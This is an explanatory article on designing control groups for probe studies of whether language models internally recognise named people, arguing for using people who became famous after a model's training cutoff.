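# Using people who became famous after a training cutoff as unknown names in language-model experiments

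## Recognition probes and the need for unknown names

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict text, and in the process it learns facts about many people. Researchers want to know whether its internal state also indicates which people it has facts about, since a model with such a signal could in principle decline to answer questions about a stranger instead of making up a biography. They usually test this by giving the model names of people it has learned facts about and names of people it hasn't, then checking whether its internal state differs between the two groups.

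A list of unknown names is harder to write than a list of known ones. Most researchers make names up, but a made-up name can differ from a real one in ways unrelated to whether the model knows the person. An alternative is to use *post-cutoff people*, real people who became famous only after the model's *training cutoff*, the date its developer gives for the latest text in the training data. For example, a singer whose first hit came out a year after that date has a real name and a public life that anyone can look up, but the model should know nothing about her.

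### How a model reads a name

Before a model processes a name, a tokenizer cuts it into *tokens*, chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. "France" is a single token, while "Mandelbrot" is split into Mand-el-bro-t in an example from *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025). The split depends on the tokenizer. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026), which tested the Bielik family of Polish language models, the same set of athletes' names took 2 to 8 tokens in the smaller models and 4 to 11 in the larger ones.

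Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers (1,536 of them in the smallest Bielik model, 4,096 in the largest). The vectors pass through a stack of layers (32 in the smallest model). In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text, and a block of artificial neurons (the MLP, or multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to that position's vector, which researchers call the *residual stream*. *Activations* are the numbers the model computes at any of these stages.

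In these models, attention covers only the current and earlier tokens. The vector at "LeBron" cannot reflect the "James" that follows, so the last token of a name is the first position where the model has the whole name, which is the basic reason for measuring there. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, recorded neurons at the final token of 200 popular names of people and places and looked for the neuron that responded most strongly and steadily to each name across different prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of those neurons were in the first six of 28 layers. When the researchers flipped and amplified the neuron for Barack Obama, a normalised score of the model's recall about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Most misspellings of Obama's name activated the same neuron. In this model, at least, the early layers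 turn the tokens of a name into something close to a representation of the person or place it refers to. The effects were weaker in the other models tested.

Measuring recognition at a name's last token has two possible drawbacks. *On the Representations of Entities* describes attempts to rebuild a whole name from the vector at its last token. With Phi-2, a small model, this worked 64% of the time, and 93% of the time when the model could also copy from the surrounding text. So the last token does not, in general, store the full name. This is probably acceptable for a recognition test, which needs a trace of familiarity rather than the spelling. Brzezinka worried that a rare string can disturb the activations at its own position merely because its tokens are rare. He therefore took his main measurements at the last token of the whole question, a few tokens after the name, and accepted a slightly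 weaker signal.

### Training a probe

A *probe* is a simple classifier that learns to predict some property of the input from a model's activations. Here the property is whether the model knows the person named. The procedure goes like this:

1. Write two lists of names and label them, 1 for known and 0 for unknown.
2. Put every name into the same sentence. Brzezinka's was the Polish for "Who is X? Answer in one sentence." Only the name varies.
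3. Run the model once on each sentence and save the vector *h* at the chosen token, layer by layer. The model itself does not change.
4. For one layer, fit a logistic regression, *p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*). The vector *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means choosing *w* and *b* so that *p* comes out high for the known names and low for the unknown ones.
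5. Score names that the probe did not train on. The common method is five-fold cross-validation: split the names into five parts, train on four, score the fifth, and rotate.
6. Repeat for the other layers.

Researchers usually summarize the scores with the *AUROC*, the probability that the probe scores a random known name above a random unknown one. Suppose three known names get scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three unknown names get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The known name scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scoring gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1.0.

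In practice, 0.5 is too low a bar, because a probe has thousands of weights, a study may have only a few dozen names, and researchers tend to report the best layer. Brzezinka shuffled the labels on 84 names a thousand times and reran the whole procedure each time, including the choice of best layer. One shuffle in twenty scored above about 0.72 to 0.74, depending on the model, so an AUROC of 0.7 from a study of that size is almost worthless as evidence. His real probes scored 0.99 or higher at telling famous athletes from invented ones.

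Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, used much the same method on Pythia, a family of models whose training text is public. They compared real people, companies and products with invented substitutes, and probes on models with more than two billion parameters scored above 0.9. The probes worked best on layers just before the middle of the network. Srinivas and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the activations encode whether a name occurred in the training text. But the probes learned to separate real names from names that another language model had generated, so the score alone doesn't show whether they detected a name's presence in the training text or some other difference between real and generated names.

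### Ferrando and colleagues: recognition features

The fullest case for an internal recognition signal comes from Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*. Their tool was the *sparse autoencoder*, a second, separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations in a more readable form. It has a large dictionary of directions and expresses each activation vector as a weighted sum of them:

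*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Training penalises the use of many directions at once, so for any given token only a few of the weights *a* are above zero. Each entry in the dictionary is called a *latent*, and it "fires" when its weight is positive. Researchers hope that individual latents correspond to things a person could name. Unlike a probe, an autoencoder is trained without labels for the things it should find. Ferrando and colleagues used ready-made autoencoders for three open models: the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

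"Do I Know This Entity?" takes its entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts: 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs. Each has attributes, such as a player's birthplace, birth date and teams, or a song's artist and album. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got every attribute wrong; the rest were discarded. The unknown entities are mostly real things that the model could not describe, whereas some other studies use invented names. The paper acknowledges that this rule makes mistakes. A model can correctly guess an attribute of an entity absent from its training data, and it can know an entity well but miss the particular attributes tested.

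The researchers then searched for latents that distinguish known entities from unknown ones. They scored each latent by the share of known entities on which it fired at the last token of the name, minus the share of unknown ones. For latents that fire more often on unknown entities, they reversed the subtraction. They did this separately for players, films, cities and songs, and kept the latent of each kind whose lowest score across the four was highest. They excluded any latent that fired on more than 2% of random text. In the smaller Gemma model, this left one latent for known entities and one for unknown entities. The first fires on LeBron James, San Francisco and the film *12 Angry Men*. The second fires on the made-up player Wilson Brown, "20 Angry Men" and "Michael Joordan". The separation between known and unknown entities grew through the early layers and peaked around the ninth.

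A latent that fires on unknown names might still have no effect on what the model does. To test this, the researchers *steered* the model by adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's question. They put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of the smaller Gemma model. Without steering, it refused some and answered others. Turning up the unknown latent made it refuse almost every question, for all four kinds of entity. Removing that direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals, while turning up the known latent reduced them only slightly. As a comparison, the researchers also steered with ten random latents at the same strength.

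For example, when asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin, although he is one of the players unknown to it. With moderate steering from the unknown latent, it replied that it had no access to such information. When asked about Wilson Brown, the model refused to answer until steering with the known latent caused it to make up an answer.

They also traced part of the mechanism to some attention heads in later layers that extract attributes from the name (one extracts "NBA" for Kawhi Leonard). These heads attend less to unknown names, and adding the unknown latent to a known name weakened their attention to it in the same way.

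The effects on refusal were weaker in the larger Gemma model, and in Llama the known latent did not lower refusals at all. The steering vectors were also large, around twice the size of the activation vector they were added to. Steering shows that a direction influences refusal, but not what the direction responds to in a name. This distinction matters because *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) later found that the direction that best detects an unfamiliar entity is different from the one that controls whether the model hallucinates.

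Ferrando and colleagues tested one rival explanation, that their latents merely track how predictable the next token is. The tokens of a famous name are easy to predict from one another, so a latent that tracked predictability would look like a recognition latent. Across ordinary web text, the correlation between firing and predictability never exceeded 0.07. This rules out the idea that the latents track predictability in general, but it is weaker evidence about names. The latents fired on no more than about 3% of tokens, so a correlation that held only within names might not show up in an average over all tokens.

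### What the unknown group has to do

The six steps of training a probe fit it to any difference that separates the two lists, whether or not that difference reflects what the model has learned about the people. If every known name were two tokens long and every unknown name five, a probe could score 1.0 on a model that had no information about any of the people named.

The unknown names are a *control group*. They should match the known names in length, language, gender, profession, period, the wording of the question, and everything else except the model's knowledge of the people. The most obvious danger is a difference in *surface cues*, which are features of the name as a string. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), a study of how memories of famous people distort a model's reading of a text, pairs each famous figure with up to four carefully matched control names: one with the same first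 name, one with the same surname, one that differs from the full name by a single edit, and an unrelated name matched for region and gender. It excludes any control name that belongs to a notable person.

However, matching removes only the differences that researchers think of. Besides his lists of famous and invented athletes, Brzezinka had a third list of real but obscure ones, and he trained a probe to distinguish the obscure from the invented. His models should know almost nothing about either group. A probe that detected only knowledge would have scored near 0.5, but his scored between 0.82 and 0.91.

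There are three candidates for the control group:

- **Invented names**, which a researcher or a model makes up to refer to nobody. They are cheap and unlimited. They do sometimes hit a real person by accident: Srinivas and colleagues counted their invented names in Pythia's training text and found the typical one there between zero and two times, against 112 times or more for the typical real one.
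- **Obscure real names**, which belong to people who have never been widely known, such as Brzezinka's lower-league athletes. The names are natural, but some of these people may have left a few lines in the training data.
- **Post-cutoff people**, whose names are just as real and who are now as prominent as the people in the known group. They work only if the cutoff is where the developer says it is, and if little had been written about them before it.

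### Famous, and known to the model

People who became famous after a model's training cutoff are useful because they are famous but unknown to the model, two properties that don't normally occur together. Fame means that many people pay attention to someone, but whether a particular model knows that person depends on what text it was trained on, when that text ended, and how much of it the model retained. Researchers often label famous names "known" without checking, and for large models and household names they will usually be right.

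A model can find a name familiar without being able to say anything reliable about the person. Brzezinka asked each model five times about each of 42 famous athletes, including the footballer Robert Lewandowski, and counted an athlete only if all five answers were correct. No athletes met this standard with the smallest model, and 19 did with the largest. The grading was harsh, since it also failed answers that ran into a length limit, and a more forgiving standard gave 6 and 33. Even so, the probe on the smallest model told famous athletes from invented ones at 0.99. "Known" therefore has at least two meanings, and the same athlete could be labelled differently for the same model, because Ferrando and colleagues' labelling rule is based on facts and Brzezinka's lists are based on fame. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a probe called KEEN that replaces the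 yes-or-no label with a prediction, made from the activations on a name, of how well the model will answer questions about it.

Models do not always recognise eminent people either, so a list of eminent people is a poor substitute for a list of people the model recognises. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models about 4,685 people and things and gave credit only for a specific, correct fact that the model could not have guessed from the question. Nearly every model recognised the Nobel laureates, but models earned credit in about 12% of cases for gold medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad and in 9% for the engineers listed as authors on the documentation of OpenAI's GPT-5. Li and Shi argue that models recognise people through named works, and that a medal is not tied to such a work.

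In the ordinary comparison, the known names are famous and the unknown ones are not, so a probe could be detecting something that goes with fame, such as the stage names of singers or the nationalities that dominate a sport. Using people who became famous after the training cutoff as the unknown names makes that explanation much less likely, because both lists then contain famous people.

Nobody seems to have published a probe study that uses people who became famous after a training cutoff as unknown names. *Entity Cloze By Date* (2022) labels each entity with a year of origin (2020 for RNA vaccines) to show whether it may have been in a model's training data, but it tests how well a model fills in a missing phrase and doesn't examine the model's internal state. The closest thing to this design is a check in an appendix by Ferrando and colleagues, who recorded how often the two latents fired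 on the titles of 283 songs released after August 2024, the cutoff they used for all three models. In Llama, the unknown latent fired on 76% of the titles and the known latent on 13.4%. The corresponding rates were 55% and 22% in the larger Gemma model, and 53% and 6% in the smaller one.

The direction is right in all three models, which is evidence that the latents respond to more than the oddness of invented names. But the results are far from clean. In both Gemma models, the unknown latent failed to fire on nearly half of the songs, and in the larger one, the known latent fired on more than a fifth of songs that the model should never have encountered. The authors acknowledge that some titles may overlap with the training data, which is easy to believe because songwriters often reuse ordinary phrases and each other's titles. People's names repeat too, but a first name and surname together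 are usually more distinctive than a song title.

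## What invented names give away, and what real names correct

An invented name for a recognition experiment should look ordinary and belong to nobody, but these aims conflict. Ordinary first names and surnames often combine into names that somebody already has, so the safest way to invent an unused name is to make it strange. But a probe can tell a strange name from a famous one even if the model recognizes neither.

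### Length and rare parts

The easiest cue to measure is length in tokens. A tokenizer keeps common strings whole and splits rare ones into pieces, so famous names tend to have fewer tokens than invented ones. A researcher can check how well this cue alone separates the two groups by computing an AUROC with each name's token count as its score, without a probe.

Brzezinka ran this check on his Polish names. In the smaller Bielik models, the famous athletes averaged 3.19 tokens and the invented ones 3.90, and token count alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.68. The larger models use a different tokenizer, which gave averages of 6.17 and 6.76 and an AUROC of 0.61. He had already tried to match the lengths. He succeeded with writers and musicians (0.50 to 0.51), but cities scored 0.64 in one tokenizer and 0.49 in the other. In the first, a few big Polish cities are single tokens, and no invented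 city can be that short. Researchers therefore have to repeat the check for every tokenizer.

Names of equal length can still differ in how rare their parts are. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that invents names for cities, countries, drugs and diseases. It chooses each letter based on the one before it, using odds taken from real names of the same kind. The researchers then discarded names that matched something real. Each step is sensible, but the program copies only letter pairs, so it can miss longer pieces that make a name look familiar, such as the "-ville" in a town's name. Discarding matches also removes some of the most realistic names.

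Language models can write more natural fakes, but researchers often instruct them not to. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, replaced the people, places and organisations in factual passages with fictitious ones, to see whether models reason less well about unfamiliar material. Their prompt bans ordinary first names and surnames, and lists Lucien, Marcelo and Henrik as bad outputs. It also bans slight edits of ordinary names, and asks for names that are pronounceable but clearly invented. One of the resulting passages mentions the liberation of Velanthor and a council formed by Tarvien Molquesp. (The prompt also forbids fantasy-style spellings.)

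Invented names are good enough for reading comprehension, where the passage supplies the facts, but they make the results harder to interpret. When Tighidet and colleagues changed only the names, on questions whose answers stayed the same, one of three models lost 3.8 percentage points of accuracy and the other two showed no clear change. The researchers interpret the drops in their benchmark as an effect of familiarity, but the new names are odd as well as unfamiliar, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. Names of people who became famous after the cutoff would help, since they are unfamiliar without being odd.

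*SynthWorlds* (2025), a benchmark set in a parallel world of invented entities, uses a milder prompt that requires fictional names and forbids references to anything that exists. It classes one city, Cycle Ridge, as a "cycling city". The words are ordinary, but the name describes the place much more neatly than most real names do.

Models also give some invented names a higher probability of being real than others. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether various things were real or fictional and recorded the probability of "real". The unmodified Qwen3-14B gave one set of invented entities an average of 25%. Another set, which included tavoxidine and Orrenhaus Labs, averaged 87 points below real entities, so its average was at most 13%. The model should have had no facts about either set, so the difference must come from the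 names or from the kinds of thing they suggest.

The oddness of invented names can at least be measured. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate 3,000 invented names from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including how much each resembled a nonsense word and how much it resembled something real. The paper used the average ratings to check whether odd names explained its main result, and the result held up. A probe study could use the ratings, like token counts, in place of the probe's scores to see how well they separate famous from invented names. If the ratings alone separated them at 0.8, a high score from the probe would be much less impressive.

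### Input embeddings

Before the first layer runs, the model looks up a vector for each token, called its *input embedding*. The vector is the same wherever the token occurs. Its norm, or length, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

‖*e*‖ = √(*e*₁² + *e*₂² + … )

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* reports that the norm is lower for unknown entities. The test used the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model, with 50 questions about invented things (such as the capital of Norlandia) and 50 matched questions about real ones. The norm alone separated the two sets with 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

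At this stage, the model has not yet combined the tokens into a name. When a name has several tokens, their embeddings can reflect how common each part is, but not whether the model has facts about the person with that full name. Single-token names like "France" are an exception, because training on text about the country shaped the token's embedding. The test covered places, science and culture, so the 83% may not carry over to people's full names. Still, a probe on a later layer has access to much of the same information, and researchers can easily check whether the norms differ between their two lists.

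The paper also has evidence that the model's signal goes beyond such cues. One attention head in the ninth layer separated common real entities from obscure real ones at 0.993. For a later experiment, the researchers divided their invented items into those that sound invented, such as Karvistan, and those that only world knowledge would expose, such as the Treaty of Valmora. The division is useful but imperfect, since "Valmora" isn't an ordinary word either.

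### The names that models invent

When researchers ask a model to invent a person and set no restrictions, it tends to reuse a small set of names. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) gave each of 20 model versions 30 prompts for the biography of a made-up expert. A version of Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025 used the name Elena Vasquez in 66% of its answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne in 93%, and the highest rate for Elara Voss among OpenAI's models was 23%. Some names also appear together. When asked for a pair of characters, the same Claude version produced Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen 23% of the time. The most common names change between versions, and the newest Claude models tested used Elena Vasquez in 10% of answers or fewer.

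Distinct names from the same generator can share parts, so deleting duplicates doesn't solve this problem. If a list of unknown people contains several Elaras and several Thornes, cross-validation will put some of them in the training set and others in the test set. The probe can then learn that "Elara" means unknown and correctly classify full names that weren't in its training set. Srinivas and colleagues also used names invented by a language model, so their probes could have done this. One remedy is to split the names so that no first name or surname appears in both sets. Another is to forbid the stock names, but this pushes the generator back towards names like Velanthor. The stock names may also be familiar to newer models, because AI-written websites and papers have spread them.

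Editing real names is a compromise. Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *NAMESAKES*, took the names of 1,269 public figures from Wikipedia and replaced each part with a similar name from the same source, keeping the first letter. Jodie Foster became Jolie Fuster. They were studying image generators, so their test was whether four pictures made from the same name show the same face. A face-recognition program turns each picture into a vector *e*ᵢ, and the spread of the four vectors around their average *ē* is

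δ = ¼ Σ ‖*e*ᵢ − *ē*‖²

A low δ suggests that the generator has memorised a particular face. To separate real names from edited ones, the researchers used δ and a second measure, which compares the faces with those produced for other names. The scores were 0.84 to 0.95, depending on the generator, for the more famous half of the list, and 0.41 to 0.56 for the least famous tenth.

A test of knowledge should behave this way, separating the names when the model could know the person and scoring near 0.5 when it probably doesn't. But the result is only weak reassurance about edited names in probe studies, because two measurements of faces are much less sensitive to spelling than a probe with thousands of weights. The edits also had some effect, since faces for edited names varied slightly more than faces for random combinations of real first names and surnames (a δ of 0.58 against 0.55).

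### Famous, obscure and invented names in the Bielik study

Brzezinka's July 2026 study tests four Bielik models (1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters) in four domains: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each domain has 42 famous, 42 obscure real and 42 invented entities, for a total of 504 questions per model. The obscure entities include small villages and minor authors. The invented ones are well-formed Polish names like "Roman Lewandowicz". He screened them by program and by hand, and also by web search in every domain except athletes.

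Besides training probes, he used a measure that needs no training. Take the activations *a*ᵢ of the MLP neurons in one layer and compute each neuron's share of the total activity:

*p*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ² / Σ *a*ⱼ²

The *inverse participation ratio* is Σ *p*ᵢ². It equals 1 if a single neuron has all the activity and 1/*N* if *N* neurons share it equally. Brzezinka's starting idea was that recalling a known person would concentrate activity in fewer neurons than making one up. He also computed the entropy of the same shares, and reported whichever of the two separated the groups better at the best layer. Neither has weights to fit, so they have much less room than a probe to learn quirks of spelling. The results for athletes were:

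| Model | Famous vs invented | Famous vs obscure real | Obscure real vs invented | Token count alone, famous vs invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.61 |

Replacing invented names with real ones did not lower the scores, as it should have if the oddness of the invented names had produced most of the separation. Famous and obscure real entities separated at 0.96 to 1.00, and probes on the athletes scored at least 0.998. In the smaller models, the obscure athletes' names were somewhat longer than the famous ones, and token count alone separated the two groups at 0.69. In the larger models, token count gave only 0.52, but the athletes separated just as well. For famous against invented writers, token count was exactly at chance, and the untrained measures still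 separated them at 0.95 to 0.98.

The comparison of obscure with invented names is harder to interpret. The untrained measures, like the probes, separated the two groups, with scores from 0.70 to 0.82. By the label-shuffling test, the lowest score is no better than chance, but the scores for the two largest models are well above it. Token count explains little of this difference, scoring 0.52 in the smaller models and 0.64 in the larger ones. Brzezinka treats 0.70 to 0.82 as an upper limit on what spelling contributes to the comparison of famous with invented names, because these scores may also reflect some real familiarity with the obscure names.

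The limit is less certain than it sounds, because famous names could differ from invented ones in ways that obscure names don't. He also chose the best layer separately for each pair of groups. The scores therefore show that the activations differ in some way between obscure and invented names, but they don't show that the measure that separates famous from invented names detects that difference.

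A probe trained on athletes, writers or musicians scored 0.985 to 0.998 on the other two groups, so it had not just learned about Polish sport. But the unknown names were invented in every domain, so a probe that detected invented names would have transferred equally well. Transfer to or from cities was sometimes much worse, as low as 0.64. The main cause was the wording of the question, which began with "What is" for cities and "Who is" for people. With the same wording for both, a probe trained on writers scored at least 0.999 on cities.

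In my view, stated plainly, the most persuasive check is a different one.

It runs the same lists through Google's Gemma 4, which has much less knowledge of Poland. With the untrained measures, famous and invented names separated at an average of 0.83 in the smaller Gemma 4 and 0.91 in the larger. The scores were lowest, at 0.66 to 0.87, for athletes and musicians, who are mostly famous in Poland. If the separation came mostly from spelling, the invented athletes should have stood out in Gemma too, although the comparison isn't perfect because Gemma splits names differently. The larger Gemma also declined to answer on all five tries for 24 of the invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones, so it treated obscure and invented people much alike.

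### What post-cutoff people add to obscure ones

On this evidence, obscure real names already remove most of the spelling problem, and they are easy to collect. The extra work of finding people who became famous after a particular date therefore needs a justification.

One reason to use people who became famous after the cutoff, rather than obscure people, is that both lists then share features that go with fame, such as stage names, which few lower-league footballers have. It is also easier to match people by both occupation and success. A researcher can pair an Olympic champion from before the cutoff with one from after it, or one prize-winning novelist with another. Obscure people with the same occupation would not have the same level of success.

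People who became famous after the cutoff also have well-documented lives, so if a model names a birthplace or a club, the researcher can check the answer. For a minor athlete the record may be thin or wrong, and for an invented one there is no right answer. Finally, the timing of their fame gives researchers a reason to expect that the model knows little about them. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* rejects obscure entities because nobody can establish that they are absent from the training data. A late rise to fame doesn't prove absence either, but it makes extensive coverage before the cutoff unlikely.

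These advantages probably add little when the goal is only to show that a recognition signal exists, because stage names are unlikely to explain scores of 0.96 to 1.00 in four domains. They matter more when the scores are moderate, as in Gemma 4, or when a researcher wants to know what the signal responds to.

### What stays unmatched

People who became famous recently are, on average, younger than people who were already famous. Fashions in first names change, so a list of new stars will contain names that are rare among older celebrities, and a probe could learn to separate generations instead of known names from unknown ones. Matching the two groups on year of birth helps. The known group would then include people who became famous young, such as footballers who were stars at eighteen, and the post-cutoff group would include some people who became famous later in life.

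The mix of nationalities can also shift, for instance when a sport or a style of music finds success in new countries. Routes to fame can change too. Someone who became known through online video may go by a username, which a tokenizer will split quite differently from a first name and surname. The simplest policy is to leave usernames out of both groups. New celebrities may also share a surname with an established one, and matching on length or nationality will not reveal this.

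A researcher can check how well the famous and post-cutoff names are matched by training a classifier on surface cues alone: token count, embedding norm, oddness ratings, and the decade in which the first name was most popular. If the classifier separates the two lists well above chance (0.5), the names need to be matched more closely.

### Comparing four groups

Every available control group has faults, but the faults differ, so it makes sense to use all of them. The researcher trains one probe on famous and invented names, fixes the layer, and uses the same probe to score new names from four groups: famous, post-cutoff, obscure real and invented. Comparing the groups in pairs gives six AUROCs. The last column of the table contains hypothetical results.

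| Pair (first group should score higher, if either does) | Differences between the groups | Score if the probe reads only knowledge | Hypothetical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous vs invented | Knowledge, naming habits of the famous, real or made-up strings | Near 1 | 0.98 |
| Famous vs obscure real | Knowledge, naming habits of the famous | Near 1 | 0.96 |
| Famous vs post-cutoff | Knowledge, generation | Near 1 | 0.93 |
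| Post-cutoff vs invented | Naming habits of the famous, generation, real or made-up strings | Near 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Post-cutoff vs obscure real | Naming habits of the famous, generation | Near 0.5 | 0.58 |
| Obscure real vs invented | Real or made-up strings | Near 0.5 | 0.64 |

Keeping the probe fixed is important. A new probe trained to tell post-cutoff names from invented ones would test whether the activations differ at all between the two groups. They almost certainly do, since the model has to process a name's spelling somehow, so a high score would not show that the original probe relies on spelling.

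In the hypothetical results, post-cutoff names score above invented ones 71% of the time, so the probe does not read knowledge alone. To see how much else it reads, it helps to convert the AUROCs into distances. If the scores in each group follow a normal curve with the same spread, then

AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2)

where *d* is the distance between the two group averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Unlike AUROCs, these distances add up. From invented to obscure real names the distance is about 0.5, from obscure to post-cutoff about 0.3, and from post-cutoff to famous about 2.1. The total of 2.9 matches the 0.98 for famous against invented names.

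The four groups suggest that knowledge accounts for about 2.1 of the 2.9 gap between famous and invented names, or a little over 70%. With only those two groups, an experimenter would have attributed the whole gap to knowledge. The 0.5 between invented and obscure names probably reflects the difference between made-up and real names, although a few lines about the obscure people in the training data would have the same effect. The 0.3 between obscure and post-cutoff names could come from stage names, from first names typical of younger people, or from articles about the post-cutoff people published before they were famous. If those articles are the cause, the model knows a little about these people, and 2.1 is an underestimate.

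If the probe separated famous from obscure people well but scored near 0.5 on famous against post-cutoff people, either it would be responding to something that famous people's names have in common, or the model would have information about the post-cutoff people after all. A score near 0.5 on post-cutoff people against invented names is a good result only if the probe scores high on famous against post-cutoff people, because a probe that detects nothing also scores 0.5.

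What counts as "near 0.5" also depends on the number of names. When two groups of *n* names don't differ, the standard error of the AUROC is roughly 1/√(6*n*). With 42 names in each group, as in the Bielik study, a fixed probe would score between 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of such comparisons, so the hypothetical 0.58 would be consistent with no difference. Narrowing the range to between 0.45 and 0.55 takes about 250 names in each group.

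## Choosing people and dating their fame against the cutoff

To decide whether someone is a post-cutoff person, a researcher needs to know when the person became famous and when the model's training text ended. Nobody officially records when someone becomes famous. Developers usually publish a training cutoff, but it can be vague, and later text sometimes gets into the training data.

### Why an existing dated list leaves people out

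*Entity Cloze By Date* collected every Wikidata entity with at least one of six dates: start time, announcement, discovery or invention, inception, point in time, or introduction. The researchers dated each entity by the earliest of these, assuming that no training text could have mentioned it before then. They looked up each entity in a September 2021 copy of English Wikipedia, discarded those with articles of fewer than 500 words, and sorted the remaining 2,100 or so by year, from 2017 to 2021.

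The assumption doesn't always hold. The list includes the 2017 Tour de France, which journalists would have written about months before it started. The list also has fewer entities for recent years (599 for 2017 but 158 for 2021), because volunteers had not yet added many of the newest ones to Wikidata. Another method is to compare an old copy of Wikidata with a new one and count every addition as a new entity. The researchers objected that this method would count an ancient queen as new if someone added her in 2022.

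The researchers left people out because they found it hard to settle on a year of origin for them. A storm or a phone becomes known at about the time it comes into existence, but a person's birth and fame can be decades apart. The Canadian physicist Donna Strickland, for example, wrote her doctoral thesis on lasers in 1988, but few people outside physics had heard of her until she shared the Nobel Prize in 2018, at 59.

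*EvoWiki* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) built a dated dataset about people, but it dated facts rather than the people. It compared copies of Wikidata from September 2021, January 2024 and May 2024, and called a fact "uncharted" if it appeared only after January 2024, the assumed cutoff. The current Wikipedia page also had to mention the fact, and the earlier version had to lack it, which removes some old facts that volunteers had added late. Without documents to consult, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 31.6% of simple questions about unchanged facts and 10.8% of those about uncharted ones. Dating facts isn't enough for a probe study, because a model can lack the latest fact about someone and still have learned a lot about them.

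### Markers for the onset of fame

*Onset of fame* here means the date from which a person receives sustained wide attention. Public records offer several ways to estimate it.

The creation date of a Wikipedia article is the easiest to find, since every article has a public edit history. But it depends on when a volunteer decided to write the article. Wikipedia had no article about Strickland when the Nobel committee announced her prize, although she had been publishing for thirty years. Articles about politicians often appear too early. English Wikipedia presumes that state legislators deserve an article, so one can exist for years before most people have heard of its subject.

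Page views are closer to what a researcher wants to measure, and Tang and colleagues use them to measure popularity. A researcher could date the start of a person's fame to the first of three consecutive months in which their article gets more than, say, 50,000 views each, so that a single week in the news doesn't count. But an article has no views before it exists, so if someone wrote it late, fame will seem to start late too. This error is more harmful than dating fame too early, because it admits people the model may know. Counts from English Wikipedia also miss earlier fame in other languages.

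The number of news stories about a person each month doesn't depend on Wikipedia's volunteers. But a search for a name also finds stories about other people with that name, and archives differ in which newspapers they cover and how far back they go.

Wikidata's dates for offices and awards are exact and easy to collect in bulk, but they may not match when a person became famous. Zohran Mamdani became mayor of New York City on January 1, 2026, but he had been famous for at least six months by then. He won the Democratic primary in June 2025, after overcoming low polling "in just a matter of months", according to Michigan Public's *Here's how Zohran Mamdani rose to top of New York City's Democratic mayoral primary* (2025). In August, the TIME profile *Zohran Mamdani Isn't Done* (Chiusano, 2025) described his path from long shot to likely mayor. Using the earliest date on record, as *Entity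 Cloze By Date* does, would date his fame too early, because he entered the New York State Assembly in January 2021.

Biomedical papers are also hard to date, because the same work can come out as a preprint, online and in print. *BioStudyBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on studies published after the agents' cutoffs, dates each paper by its earliest appearance in any form. This rule excluded 95 candidates that had earlier preprints. A similar rule for people would exclude nearly everyone, because most adults who become famous have already left some written trace. A workable compromise is to estimate when fame began from both page views and news volume, use the earlier date, and assess older traces separately.

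### Effective cutoffs

A training cutoff gives no indication of how much recent text there was. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, therefore distinguished it from the *effective cutoff*, the date up to which a model's knowledge of a given source actually reaches. They estimated effective cutoffs with *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens,

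perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ log *P*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁) )

where *P* is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. Text that resembles the training data tends to have a low perplexity.

Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most frequently edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version and averaged the results for each month, leaving out the most extreme 5%. They treated the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

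For Pythia and two other models trained on the Pile, a public dataset, the lowest point was around March 2020. That is also the date of the Wikipedia copy that the Pile includes three times. The RedPajama models predicted versions from mid-2019 best, even though their training data contain a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

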